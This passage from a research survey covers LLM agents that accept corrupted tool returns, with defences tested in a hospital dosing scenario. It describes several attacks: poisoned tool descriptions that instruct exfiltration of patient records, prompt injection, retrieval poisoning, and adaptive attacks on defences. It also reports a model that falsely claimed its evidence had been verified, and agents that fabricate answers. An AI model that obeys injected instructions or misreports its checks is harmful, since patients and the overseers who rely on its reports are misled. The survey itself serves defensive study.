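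| Finance | Past prices, volatility, and whether a stock's rating is within the client's limit | Whether breaking news is true and how it will affect prices | Soon for a false headline, perhaps years later for an unsuitable investment |
| Law | Whether a decision exists and exactly what it says | Whether it still applies and fits the facts of the case | Often when the opposing lawyers or the judge read the filing |

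Finance has the most errors that a simple program could catch. For example, one line of code can compare a stock's rating with a client's limit, provided that the rating comes from a source the corrupted tool doesn't control. False headlines are harder to handle, because an agent may sell its shares before anyone can deny them.

In law, the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, but only in documents it sees. A false authority in private advice about a contract may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. Scholarly reviews often have no such opponent. Checking that a paper exists is easy, but the check has to use a different index from the one that returned the paper. Even then, a real index can contain fake papers, as the bixonimania preprints showed.

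The pharmacist's 50 mg is more like the stock rating than the legal argument, because it can be checked against the drug's official label. Whether the correct 5 mg is safe for a patient with several other illnesses is a matter of judgement that no database lookup can settle.

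## Getting the agent to check its tools

The agent could catch the pharmacist's false 50 mg figure by checking the drug's official label, but only if something makes it check. A developer can add an instruction, tag what the tools return, train the model further or run each task twice. With any of these methods, the agent has to reject more false results without also rejecting true ones.

### Telling the agent to check

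The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models, adding one at a time to the usual prompt. In "Compare", they told the agent to weigh the tool's result against its own knowledge and the limits of the task. In "Verify", they told it to make one further check if the result conflicted with either, and to look for independent evidence instead of repeating the same call. In "Disclose", they told it to report conflicting evidence to the user and explain its choice. Each cell in the table below shows accuracy when the tool returned clean results, then the rate at which the agent adopted plausible false ones.

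| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code tool | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

"Verify" offers the best balance, since it lowered adoption for all three tools and did not reduce accuracy. But the gains in search are smaller than they look. On questions where the falsehood reached the agent both with and without the instruction, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 percentage points and "verify" by 4.0.

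In search, almost all the accuracy lost with "compare" came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models averaged about 95% both before and after. Qwen3-30B apparently began to answer from stored knowledge instead of searching. In the corrupted runs, false content reached it on 49% of the questions, down from 90%, and it can answer only about 42% of the questions without a tool.

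The same instruction had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4-mini, which received false content on 96% of questions, up from 71%. Although its adoption rate fell by about 16 points, the share of all its answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 51% to 54%. For Qwen3-30B, that share fell from 74% to 38%. A hospital that compared only adoption rates would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.4-mini benefited more.

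Results for calculations also varied by model. "Compare" lowered GPT-5.4-mini's adoption by 25 points, and "verify" lowered it by 7. For the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, "compare" lowered adoption by 7 points and "verify" by 29. A developer therefore has to test an instruction on the model that will use it.

The experiment was also a hard test for "verify", because the further check was usually corrupted too. Every new search returned the same false answer, and a second call to the sub-agent returned the same summary. The code tool multiplied every number it printed by the same factor throughout a problem, though an agent could have exposed this by asking it to compute 2 + 2. "Verify" might work better when a second source is clean.

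The instruction applies only when the agent notices a conflict. If the pharmacist's drug is too new for the model to know, 50 mg won't conflict with anything it learned. For high-risk answers such as doses, requiring the second check every time would be safer.

The "Disclose" instruction hardly changed adoption on average, but it raised Muse Glimmer's adoption of the sub-agent's false claims from 49.9% to 61.5%. Yang and colleagues measured only adoption and accuracy here, so it is unclear whether users received more warnings, which was the instruction's main purpose.

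A vague request for criticism can lead a reviewer to reject correct answers. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used a second, stronger model to review agents' answers. In an early version, they only asked it whether an answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The reviewer was judging facts it could not verify, so the researchers moved most of the decision into ordinary program code.

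Letting the agent reason before it answers seems to help more reliably. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their agents, the share of runs that ended in a fabricated answer rose by 8.3 percentage points. The Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning also had lower adoption rates.

### Labelling sources and reliability

A provider can help the agent judge a result by attaching information about where it came from. Yang and colleagues labelled corrupted search results with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), a reliability score (0.10, 0.50 or 0.95) or the word "low" or "high". The labels had no statistically significant effect until the researchers also told the models to consider them.

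Even then, the effects were small. Average adoption of the falsehood was 75.4% without labels, 70.3% with "low" and 74.9% with "high". On questions where the falsehood appeared under both labels, adoption was 4.4 percentage points lower with "low" than with "high". A score of 0.10 should have been a strong hint to look elsewhere, but adoption was still 71.5%. Adoption was also similar for Reuters (72.2%) and X (71.1%).

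Some of the improvement came from the instruction rather than the labels. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption fell from 81.4% to below 75% with every label, even "high" and 0.95. Comparing "low" with "high" is therefore the best way to measure what a label adds, because the instruction was the same in both cases.

Yang and colleagues labelled only corrupted results, so it is unknown how much harm a "low" label would do on a true result. In practice, the labels would also have to come from somebody who could tell good results from bad ones. A guideline database normally deserves a "high" rating, but that rating describes the database's usual quality, so the 50 mg record would get it too. A malicious provider could write any label it liked.

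### Training the model to resist

Training requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital that uses a commercial model through an interface usually can't train it. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of training on open models, using synthetic search results.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. One version used 194 successful runs with clean results, and a "recovery" version added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a falsehood. Preference training used 327 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair were to the same corrupted result, and the training made the model more likely to produce the one that resisted. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers to 452 questions, each with a clean and a corrupted result, and were rewarded for correct ones. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy with clean results, followed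 by the change in adoption.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, clean examples | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Supervised, with recovery examples | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Preference training was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models, though only Qwen3-30B's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. Reinforcement learning produced no changes distinguishable from zero. Supervised fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures, possibly because it was imitating another model's runs.

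Yang and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each word. After distillation, Gemma 4 12B's accuracy with clean results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, depending on the mix of training examples. Adoption rose slightly. The trained versions received the falsehood on at most 180 of 418 questions, compared with 359 before training, so they had probably learned to search less.

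This kind of training is probably difficult because a plausible false result looks like a true one unless the model already has the answer or can find other evidence. Training on examples of resistance can teach a model to rely more on stored knowledge, or to distrust searches in general, but neither helps with a fact it never learned. The experiments were also small, with a few hundred examples each, and larger ones that reward the agent for finding a second source might do better.

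### What activations reveal

A model's activations might contain signs that a result is false even when its answer shows none. To look for these signs, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations recorded from three models using the code tool, just after the first calculation result came back. They included only runs in which the model went on to accept the result, so the probe could not succeed merely by detecting that the model was about to reject it.

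The probe separated clean from corrupted results almost perfectly on problems that were not in its training data. Its AUROC values were 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen corrupted run higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The models could solve most of these problems alone, so their activations may well have reflected a mismatch between the result and a rough estimate of the answer. But the corrupted numbers also differed from the clean ones in size and possibly in format. Some were up to 101 times too large or too small, and multiplying a rounded number may have left it with an unusual number of decimal places. A probe could detect these differences even if nothing in the model represented the result as wrong. The experiment also covered only calculations, so it provides no evidence about a false name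 or an unfamiliar dose.

Steering tests whether the difference between activations after corrupted and clean results affects behaviour. The researchers averaged this difference, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it worked on 100 new problems. If the difference represented suspicion, adding it should make the model reject false results and look for the right answer. Each cell below gives adoption, accuracy with corrupted results and accuracy with clean ones.

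| Model | No steering | Weak steering (0.25) | Strong steering (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 58% / 23% / 100% | 45% / 29% / 100% | 3% / 2% / 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46% / 28% / 100% | 42% / 29% / 99% | 31% / 27% / 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28% / 17% / 100% | 25% / 7% / 99% | 23% / 10% / 24% |

Weak steering helped Qwen3-30B and made little difference to GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma's adoption fell slightly, but so did its accuracy. Strong steering nearly eliminated adoption in Qwen3-30B by leaving it unable to solve most problems, even with a working tool.

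Gemma's results are also evidence against interpreting the difference as suspicion. Steering Gemma moderately in the opposite direction raised its accuracy with corrupted results from 17% to 36%, while adoption stayed about the same. A pattern can reliably mark corrupted results without causing a model to accept or reject them.

### Running the task again

A second attempt doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it roughly doubles the time and cost of every answer. Tao and Yin compared three kinds of second attempt on 118 ToxicBench tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

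In a plain retry, the agent started again with the original question and no record of its first answer. In explicit verification, the second run received the first answer as an untrusted claim and had to check it against the source data. The checklist version also gave the agent a list of things to examine in both runs, such as units, filters, denominators, column meanings and dates. The final answer always came from the second run.

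| Method | Success, clean | Success, corrupted | Average time, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 99% | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain retry | 99% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Explicit verification | 92% | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with checklist | 98% | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain retry did best, although the agent had no instruction to be careful. Explicit verification scored lower partly because the automatic scorer missed some of its correct answers. When people scored 20 of the corrupted tasks, the plain retry and explicit verification both reached 100%, the checklist 95% and the single attempt 80%. The results support a second attempt, but they don't show that telling the agent to verify adds any benefit.

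The plain retry worked so well because the proxy altered only one return per task, usually during the first run. The second run then had working tools, and its answer replaced the first. This explains why the retry's 100% is so close to the 99% for a single attempt with clean tools.

If a false record stays in the database, it can mislead the second run just as it did the first. When Tao and Yin corrupted every matching return, agents still adopted the falsehood after a relevant check in 3% to 38% of the runs in which it reached them, depending on the method and the type of task. On ten of these tasks, scored by people, the plain retry succeeded 80% of the time and the checklist 70%.

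A more controlled experiment used 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The agent had already accepted a false total, average or count. It then either reviewed its work or started again, and either way received a new result for the same query. When the new result was correct, 47 of 48 reviews and all 48 retries gave the right answer. When the new result repeated the false figure, all 96 attempts failed.

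The agents could still have found the correct answer in that last condition, because only the original query returned a false result. The table's rows and all other queries were unaffected. An agent that received a false average could have queried the sum and the count, then divided the sum by the count. None of the agents successfully ran a different query. Access to correct data is therefore not enough, and an instruction to check should name another way to get the answer.

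Agents also have little reason to retry on their own when nothing looks broken. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents incomplete or malformed data from tool calls that appeared to succeed. In 554 of 609 such runs, the agent repeated the call no more than once.

Retrying carries a separate risk when a tool changes something rather than just looking up information. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. If the pharmacist's agent ordered a drug and then retried after a timeout, the hospital might receive two orders. The proposed remedy is to check whether the first action succeeded before repeating it.

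### What makes a check independent

Tao and Yin distinguish three kinds of independence. The agent may look at something other than the original result, reach the answer by a new action, or use a different source. Their measure of checking requires only the first two, and ToxicBench doesn't test the third.

A small calculation shows why the source matters most. Suppose two reference tools share a supplier, and the supplier's data is wrong for 1% of drugs. Each tool also introduces its own error for 4% of the remaining drugs. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that both tools are wrong about a drug is

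0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04² ≈ 1.2%.

Adding a third tool from the same supplier lowers the chance that all the tools are wrong only to about 1.0%. More tools from that supplier can't bring it below the supplier's own 1% failure rate, whereas two tools from separate suppliers could both be wrong much less often.

A check must also test the claim in question. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the locations of the events made the evidence physically impossible. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that didn't assess locations, then reported that the timestamps had been verified and were fully consistent. None of the eleven models in that case challenged the impossibility. Similarly, a tool that confirms a drug's name and manufacturer provides no evidence about its dose.

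### Choosing a check

The best check depends on what the tool returned. This table breaks down the adoption rates from Yang and colleagues' test of instructions.

| Content | No instruction | Compare | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 21.6% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Multiplication | 48.3% | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Logarithm | 66.6% | 53.0% | 58.7% |
| Fact that never changes | 72.6% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Fast-changing fact | 80.3% | 76.0% | 77.6% |
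| Summary of a well-known older paper | 25.8% | 21.8% | 23.5% |
| Summary of a 19th-century novel | 33.0% | 11.4% | 23.5% |
| Summary of a paper newer than the model | 58.2% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

The agent should check a calculation by redoing it from the original inputs with a different method. A model can do this itself for simple arithmetic, such as the Cockcroft–Gault formula, but it should use a separate program for logarithms and powers. The agent can also test the calculator on a case with a published answer, which could expose a wrong coefficient if the case uses the same formula. Neither check would catch a weight that a nurse had entered in pounds instead of kilograms, so the agent must also check the inputs against the patient's record.

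The model's stored knowledge is a useful first check on a stable fact, such as the usual dose of a common old painkiller. In the search tests, "compare" lowered clean accuracy on unchanging facts slightly, from 97.7% to 96.0%. If the tool and the model disagree, the agent should consult another source before choosing between them.

When a tool returns a recent fact that conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, the conflict is only weak evidence that the tool is wrong, because the fact may have changed since training. The agent needs a dated source from a different organisation. For the pharmacist's new drug, that could be the regulator's current label, provided the guideline publisher doesn't copy its doses from that label. Two web pages that repeat the same press release count as one source.

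An agent should be able to trace a delegated summary back to the original document. It can ask the sub-agent which passage supports each important claim, then open that passage with another tool. Comparing summaries with stored knowledge helped with novels but did little for new papers, and it lowered accuracy on clean summaries of novels from 60.0% to 49.5%. A second sub-agent that reads the same corrupted page is likely to repeat the falsehood.

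The agent also needs a rule for disagreements it can't resolve. Tao and Yin tried a version that declined to answer whenever two attempts disagreed. It stopped agents from adopting falsehoods without checking them, but it solved only 65% of 20 numerical tasks with clean tools and 35% with corrupted ones. A version that checked a second time only on error-prone questions, such as those about rankings and ratios, solved 90% with clean tools and 70% with corrupted ones.

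A refusal also withholds information the user could act on. If the label gives 5 mg and the guideline database gives 50 mg, the agent should report both doses with their sources and recommend neither, so that the pharmacist can determine which is correct before a patient receives the drug.

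## Checking tools and their returns outside the model

The pharmacist's agent can report both 5 mg and 50 mg only if something makes it look up the second figure, and an instruction in the prompt doesn't do this reliably. A hospital can instead add checks to the software around the model or to the tools' data, or assign them to a person, but each check covers only some corruption points.

| Where the corruption is | Check | What can still get through |
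|---|---|---|
| A tool's description of itself | Generate the description from the tool's code | False data from an accurately described tool |
| A description that steers the agent's use of other tools | Keep suspect descriptions apart during planning | False data, and probably exaggerated descriptions |
| The connection or wrapper | Verify a digital signature | Errors made before signing |
| A database record | Keep a version history and approve changes | Errors in the first version, or ones the approver misses |
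| A web page or planted document | Combine answers from independent documents | Falsehoods that most of the documents share |
| Instructions hidden in a return | Separate instructions from data | False statements |
| Outdated, incomplete or misdirected patient data | Compare with an authoritative record | Errors in that record |

The knowledge-graph screen described earlier also works outside the model, but its graph appears to contain no doses.

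### Descriptions written from the tool's code

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep exaggerated claims out of tool descriptions by discarding the developer's text and generating a new description from the program code. The software finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, follows every call from there, and removes code that the tool can never reach. A language model then summarises the rest.

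An attacker could also hide advertising in the code, so the software deletes programmers' comments, shortens names to 20 characters and removes promotional words such as "best". Finally, an agent tests the draft's claims by running the tool, and the software deletes those that fail. One claim, that a spreadsheet tool added a missing equals sign to formulas, proved false when the trial run ended in an error.

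The team tested 52 tools on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the developers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones. Half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have slightly favoured those descriptions. Many of the developers' descriptions were poor even without an attack, and seven tools had no description of their inputs. With the cheapest commercial model, a new description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

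The generated text contained none of the harmful or exaggerated wording from seven publicly known poisoned descriptions. One of those descriptions was for a tool that converts company names to stock symbols, as the helper does in the attack by Li, Cui and colleagues.

In a harder test, a language model repeatedly renamed functions and variables in a copy of each tool to make the copy's generated description more attractive. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the copy over the original between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Ye and colleagues found no upward trend and conclude that the method is robust. But even without a trend, an attacker could publish the version that reached 67.4%, which would give them an advantage if that score wasn't due to chance.

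Accurate descriptions also don't ensure that agents choose the safer tool. When the researchers removed the security checks from a tool, agents chose the weakened version over the original 41.6% of the time. Agents might therefore choose a dose calculator without an upper limit almost as often as one with it.

The method requires inspectable code and assumes that the code is not openly malicious. Eight of the 20 tool servers in the original sample dropped out because they were remote or required paid accounts. The hospital could use the method on the dose calculator that its developer downloaded, but probably not on the publisher's guideline database. If a calculator had one wrong coefficient, the method's description would presumably still name the intended formula.

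### Keeping descriptions apart during planning

A poisoned tool description can make an agent misuse a different tool. For example, the description of a unit converter might tell the agent to e-mail a patient's record to an outside address before calculating a dose. The agent can obey without calling the converter.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defence against this attack. Before a tool call runs, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether its inputs come from the request or from earlier returns. Tool-Guard still relies on a model's judgement, but its checks leave out the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can't influence them directly.

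If a call fails either check, the software moves the called tool to a separate list. It then asks the planning model for the next step twice, once with the descriptions from each list. In the example, the e-mail tool moves to the separate list, so the converter's description can no longer affect how the agent uses e-mail. The agent can still send a message if the task requires one.

Tool-Guard's main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as banking and travel booking. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 10.3% of the time without a defence and 0.8% with Tool-Guard, averaged over five runs. With Tool-Guard, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When attackers who knew about the defence optimised their descriptions, their best method succeeded 15.5% of the time without Tool-Guard and 2.1% with it. An agent with Tool-Guard used about 45% more text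 than an unprotected one and took about 3.7 times as long.

Shi and colleagues also tried the checks without the two lists. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded no more often, but the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 72.2% to 55.7%. The checks therefore seem to do most of the blocking, while the lists help the agent complete more tasks.

All of these tests measured unwanted actions, such as sending money to an attacker. Tool-Guard would do little against false data, because its check on inputs accepts values from earlier returns. If the patient record wrongly gives a weight of 132 kg, 132 counts as a well-supported input for the dose calculator. An exaggerated tool description would probably pass the check too, since calling a search tool described as fast is a reasonable step in a search task.

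### Signatures and version histories

A digital signature can show whether a return changed on its way to the agent. The guideline publisher signs each record with a secret key, and the hospital's software verifies the signature with the matching public key. If an intruder or a faulty wrapper changes 5 mg to 50 mg after the publisher has signed the record, verification fails and the software can withhold the record. The hospital should verify records as close to the model as possible, because any component that handles a record after verification could alter it.

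If an editor types the wrong dose, 50 mg, before the publisher signs the record, the signature will still be valid. An outdated record also keeps its valid signature, so the signed content should include a version number and an expiry date.

A version history helps reviewers trace changes at the source, and the database can hold back any large change to a dose until a second editor approves it. If the publisher doesn't offer this, the hospital can save its own copy each night and compare it with the previous one. Checking whether a dose has risen tenfold since the day before requires no medical knowledge, so a program can do it. But the comparison won't find a dose that was wrong from the start.

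Some defences label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences depend on someone assigning the first label correctly. Most such systems trust whatever the user types, even if the user has pasted it from an unreliable web page. One system, FIDES, treats unlabelled data as trusted by default, but a hospital should treat it as untrusted.

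### A vote among independent documents

Nobody can sign every web page, but a search usually returns several documents, and an attacker may control only one of them. An ordinary RAG system puts them all into one prompt, where a single false passage can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that usually has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One false passage can then corrupt only one of the separate answers.

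If there are only a few possible answers, the system can take a vote. If *k*′ of the passages are false and the leading answer among the genuine passages is ahead of the runner-up by more than *k*′ votes, the false passages cannot change the result, whatever they contain.

For the pharmacist's drug, suppose the agent finds five sources and one is false. If all four genuine sources give 5 mg, that dose wins by at least 4 votes to 1. Now suppose three genuine sources give 5 mg and one gives 10 mg, the dose for patients with better kidney function. The 5 mg dose then leads by two votes among the genuine sources. An attacker would do best to support 10 mg instead of inventing 50 mg, but 5 mg would still win by 3 to 2. If two genuine sources give 5 mg, one gives 10 mg and one gives no dose, the lead is only one vote, and the false source can force a tie.

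Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "5 mg twice a day" and "10 mg daily in two doses". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

The researchers tested this version with one false passage in ten, on 100 short factual questions and the older Mistral-7B model. Under one known poisoning attack, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the questions and the correct answer to 16%. RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 15% and the correct answer to 72%. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could also prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put into one passage. In speed tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as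 long as ordinary RAG.

The method works only if useful genuine passages outnumber false ones. When five of the ten passages were false, Xiang and colleagues could no longer guarantee any correct answers. This seriously limits its use for new and rare drugs, which have few accurate pages. The documents must also be independent; otherwise, three copies of one mistaken press release could outvote two correct sources.

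Later methods choose documents before the model writes its answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a separate model to find pairs of documents that contradict each other, then keeps the largest group without a contradiction. It gives more weight to documents with a high search rank or reliability score. RobustRAG does not use rank because attackers can manipulate it.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of retrieved passages by their embeddings. It looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups and uses the group at its centre, so most of the groups have to be free of false passages. If five passages are grouped in pairs, for example, one false passage leaves 6 of the 10 possible pairs clean, but two leave only 3. In a test on the MS MARCO question set with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system gave the correct answer 71% of the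 time and the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

The mathematical guarantee in *PRA-RAG* limits how far false passages can shift the embedding, but not how wrong the answer can be. Two guideline passages that differ only in whether they give a dose of 5 mg or 50 mg would probably have very similar embeddings, so a shift too small to matter for most questions could still lead to a tenfold overdose.

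### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a model reads instructions and data in the same context. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates them with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program before the agent reads any outside content. A quarantined model reads that content but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes values from one step to the next.

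For the pharmacist, the program would look up the guideline record, have the quarantined model extract the dose, and display the result. A hidden command to send the patient's details elsewhere would fail, because the program contains no such step. But if the record falsely lists the dose as 50 mg, the quarantined model would correctly extract that figure and the program would display it, with no change to the agent's actions.

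In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that e-mails a user's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a new step to the plan, but it can change the content of the message. They also suggest restricting what a quarantined model may return, for instance to a number. This would keep out a hidden command, but a wrong number, such as 50 instead of 5, would still be accepted.

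*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through formal analysis. It also examines tags, which CaMeL uses to record whether each value came from a trusted source. With tags, the software could refuse to order a drug if the dose came from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse correct doses from that source. If the hospital marked the guideline database as trusted, the software would accept the false 50 mg dose.

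Tags that follow only the data can also miss indirect influence. For example, if the program uses an untrusted laboratory result to choose between two fixed doses with trusted tags, the dose the patient receives is still tagged as trusted.

Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. They caution that most tests of such systems use a fixed set of attacks. When other researchers adapted their attacks to 12 earlier defences, which worked on or inside the model, the attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

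In a more encouraging experiment of their own, they tested Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, on a small Qwen2.5 model. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Neither this experiment nor the CaMeL results measured whether users received false facts.

### Comparing returns with the patient record

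*MedToolFault* tests whether clinical agents can recover from tool faults, and *MedGuard* is a program that sits between the agent and its tools to help it recover. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (not the POTEMKIN team) built both. Their main test used 255 tasks in a simulated electronic health record system, and 60 of those tasks required the agent to change a record. They ran eight small open models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and tested each of the nine configurations on the same 806 combinations of task and fault.

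| Fault | Number of tests | MedGuard's response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool no longer accepts a certain input name | 152 | Look up the current name and correct the request |
| Temporary service error | 255 | Retry the read a limited number of times |
| Outdated patient data | 71 | Read the authoritative record and all its pages |
| Data from another patient | 104 | Check the patient's identity and read the right record |
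| A preliminary result that conflicts with the final one | 104 | Check the source and whether the result is final |
| A timeout that leaves it unclear whether a change was saved | 120 | Compare the record before and after the change |

Only 279 of the tests (about 35%) used outdated, misdirected or preliminary data, which resembles the corrupted returns in the pharmacist's case. In the rest, the tool returned an error or left the outcome unclear, so the overall results don't show how well MedGuard handles false content alone.

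A run counted as a safe success only if the agent answered correctly, made every required change, and made no forbidden ones. On the tasks each configuration had solved without faults or MedGuard, unguarded agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the fault tests, and MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. The table gives success rates for all tasks, then the paired gain for only these solved tasks.

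| Model | No faults, unguarded | Faults, unguarded | Faults, with MedGuard | Paired gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 |
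| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 |

The paired gain can make a weak agent look better than it is. Llama's gain of 20.2 points comes from just 34 tasks, and the model still failed more than 86% of all fault tests with MedGuard.

In a follow-up with four models, the researchers also compared MedGuard with a written checklist for verifying patients' identities, evidence and changes to records. MedGuard raised safe success over the checklist by 14.3 points for Qwen3.5, 18.9 for Ministral and 17.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, but had no clear advantage for Llama. Turning off MedGuard's verification of returned data lowered success by 6.5 to 15.6 points for the same three models.

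MedGuard searches for matching entries before changing a record and again after a timeout, to avoid creating duplicates when it retries. If it finds exactly one new entry, it treats the change as saved. If it finds none, it retries the change once. In 60 tests where the change had been saved despite the timeout, Qwen3-8B with reasoning created 51 duplicates with a simple retry rule and 5 without any guard. No configuration created a duplicate with MedGuard in these tests.

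Other unsafe changes became more common in some models. In 202 fault tests that required a change, the number of runs with an unsafe record fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5, but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi. It also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. One possible reason for the increases is that an agent that gets past a fault has more chances to write something wrong. A hospital that looked only at success rates would have approved MedGuard for all four.

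Better safety results can also hide a loss of useful work. In a test of MedGuard on data from another source, Qwen3.5's unsafe records fell from 12 to zero in 435 runs, but its successes fell from 481 to 297 in 732 runs. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests.

MedGuard's method for changes assumes that a saved entry is visible at once and that nobody else is editing the record, but in real hospital systems several people and programs often work on one record. When the researchers temporarily hid a saved entry from MedGuard's check, all four models they tested had 0 successes in 60 attempts. MedGuard's rule in that situation is to write the entry again, even though the first one exists. When another program made a matching entry at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 3 successes in 120 tests to only 60.

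The main limitations are that *MedToolFault* tests faults rather than attacks, and that MedGuard needs a trustworthy record to check against. If a nurse wrongly enters a patient's weight as 132 kg, MedGuard will find the same wrong weight when it rechecks the record. An attacker who changes the authoritative record would get past MedGuard in the same way. MedGuard could detect that the pharmacist's agent has the wrong patient's kidney function, but not that the publisher's guideline gives the wrong dose. The study involved no patient care, and Zhan, Zeng and colleagues do not claim that MedGuard is ready to authorise clinical actions without human oversight.

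### What a human reviewer must see

A pharmacist who sees only "50 mg twice a day, according to the guideline" can judge the dose from memory but can't check it. To check it, they need the patient details the agent used, the original guideline record next to the agent's answer, and the dose from a second source. The screen should also show when the record last changed and its previous contents. To spot missing warnings, the pharmacist needs a list of what a safe answer must cover, such as allergies, interactions and kidney function, with any empty items marked.

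Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They suggest that tracing which data influenced each action, as CaMeL can do, may make review more efficient. The pharmacist could then check the database record that the 50 mg came from instead of reading every return.

Reviewing every answer soon becomes impractical. If the agent answered 200 dose questions a day and each review took two minutes, the reviews would take nearly seven hours a day. The hospital could require a review only when two sources disagree, no second source exists, the record has changed recently, or a mistake with the drug would be especially dangerous. Ordinary software should apply these rules, because an agent that has accepted a false dose has no reason to request a review.

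It is still unclear how often clinicians would catch false advice from a corrupted tool, but a hospital can measure its own rate with simulated cases. It should mix correct answers with wrong doses and missing warnings, without telling the pharmacists being tested which are which, and count both the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject. The sample has to be fairly large, because a group that caught all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

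### After a tool turns out to be corrupted

Suppose a pharmacist notices the false 50 mg record. The hospital should first cut off the agent's access to the guideline database, even if only one record seems wrong, because nobody yet knows how many others are. It should save the logs and a copy of the false record before anyone corrects the record. It also needs to clear copies from caches, search indexes and the agent's memory, or the agent may keep using the false dose while the database is offline. Until access is restored, the agent should tell users that it can't look up guideline doses.

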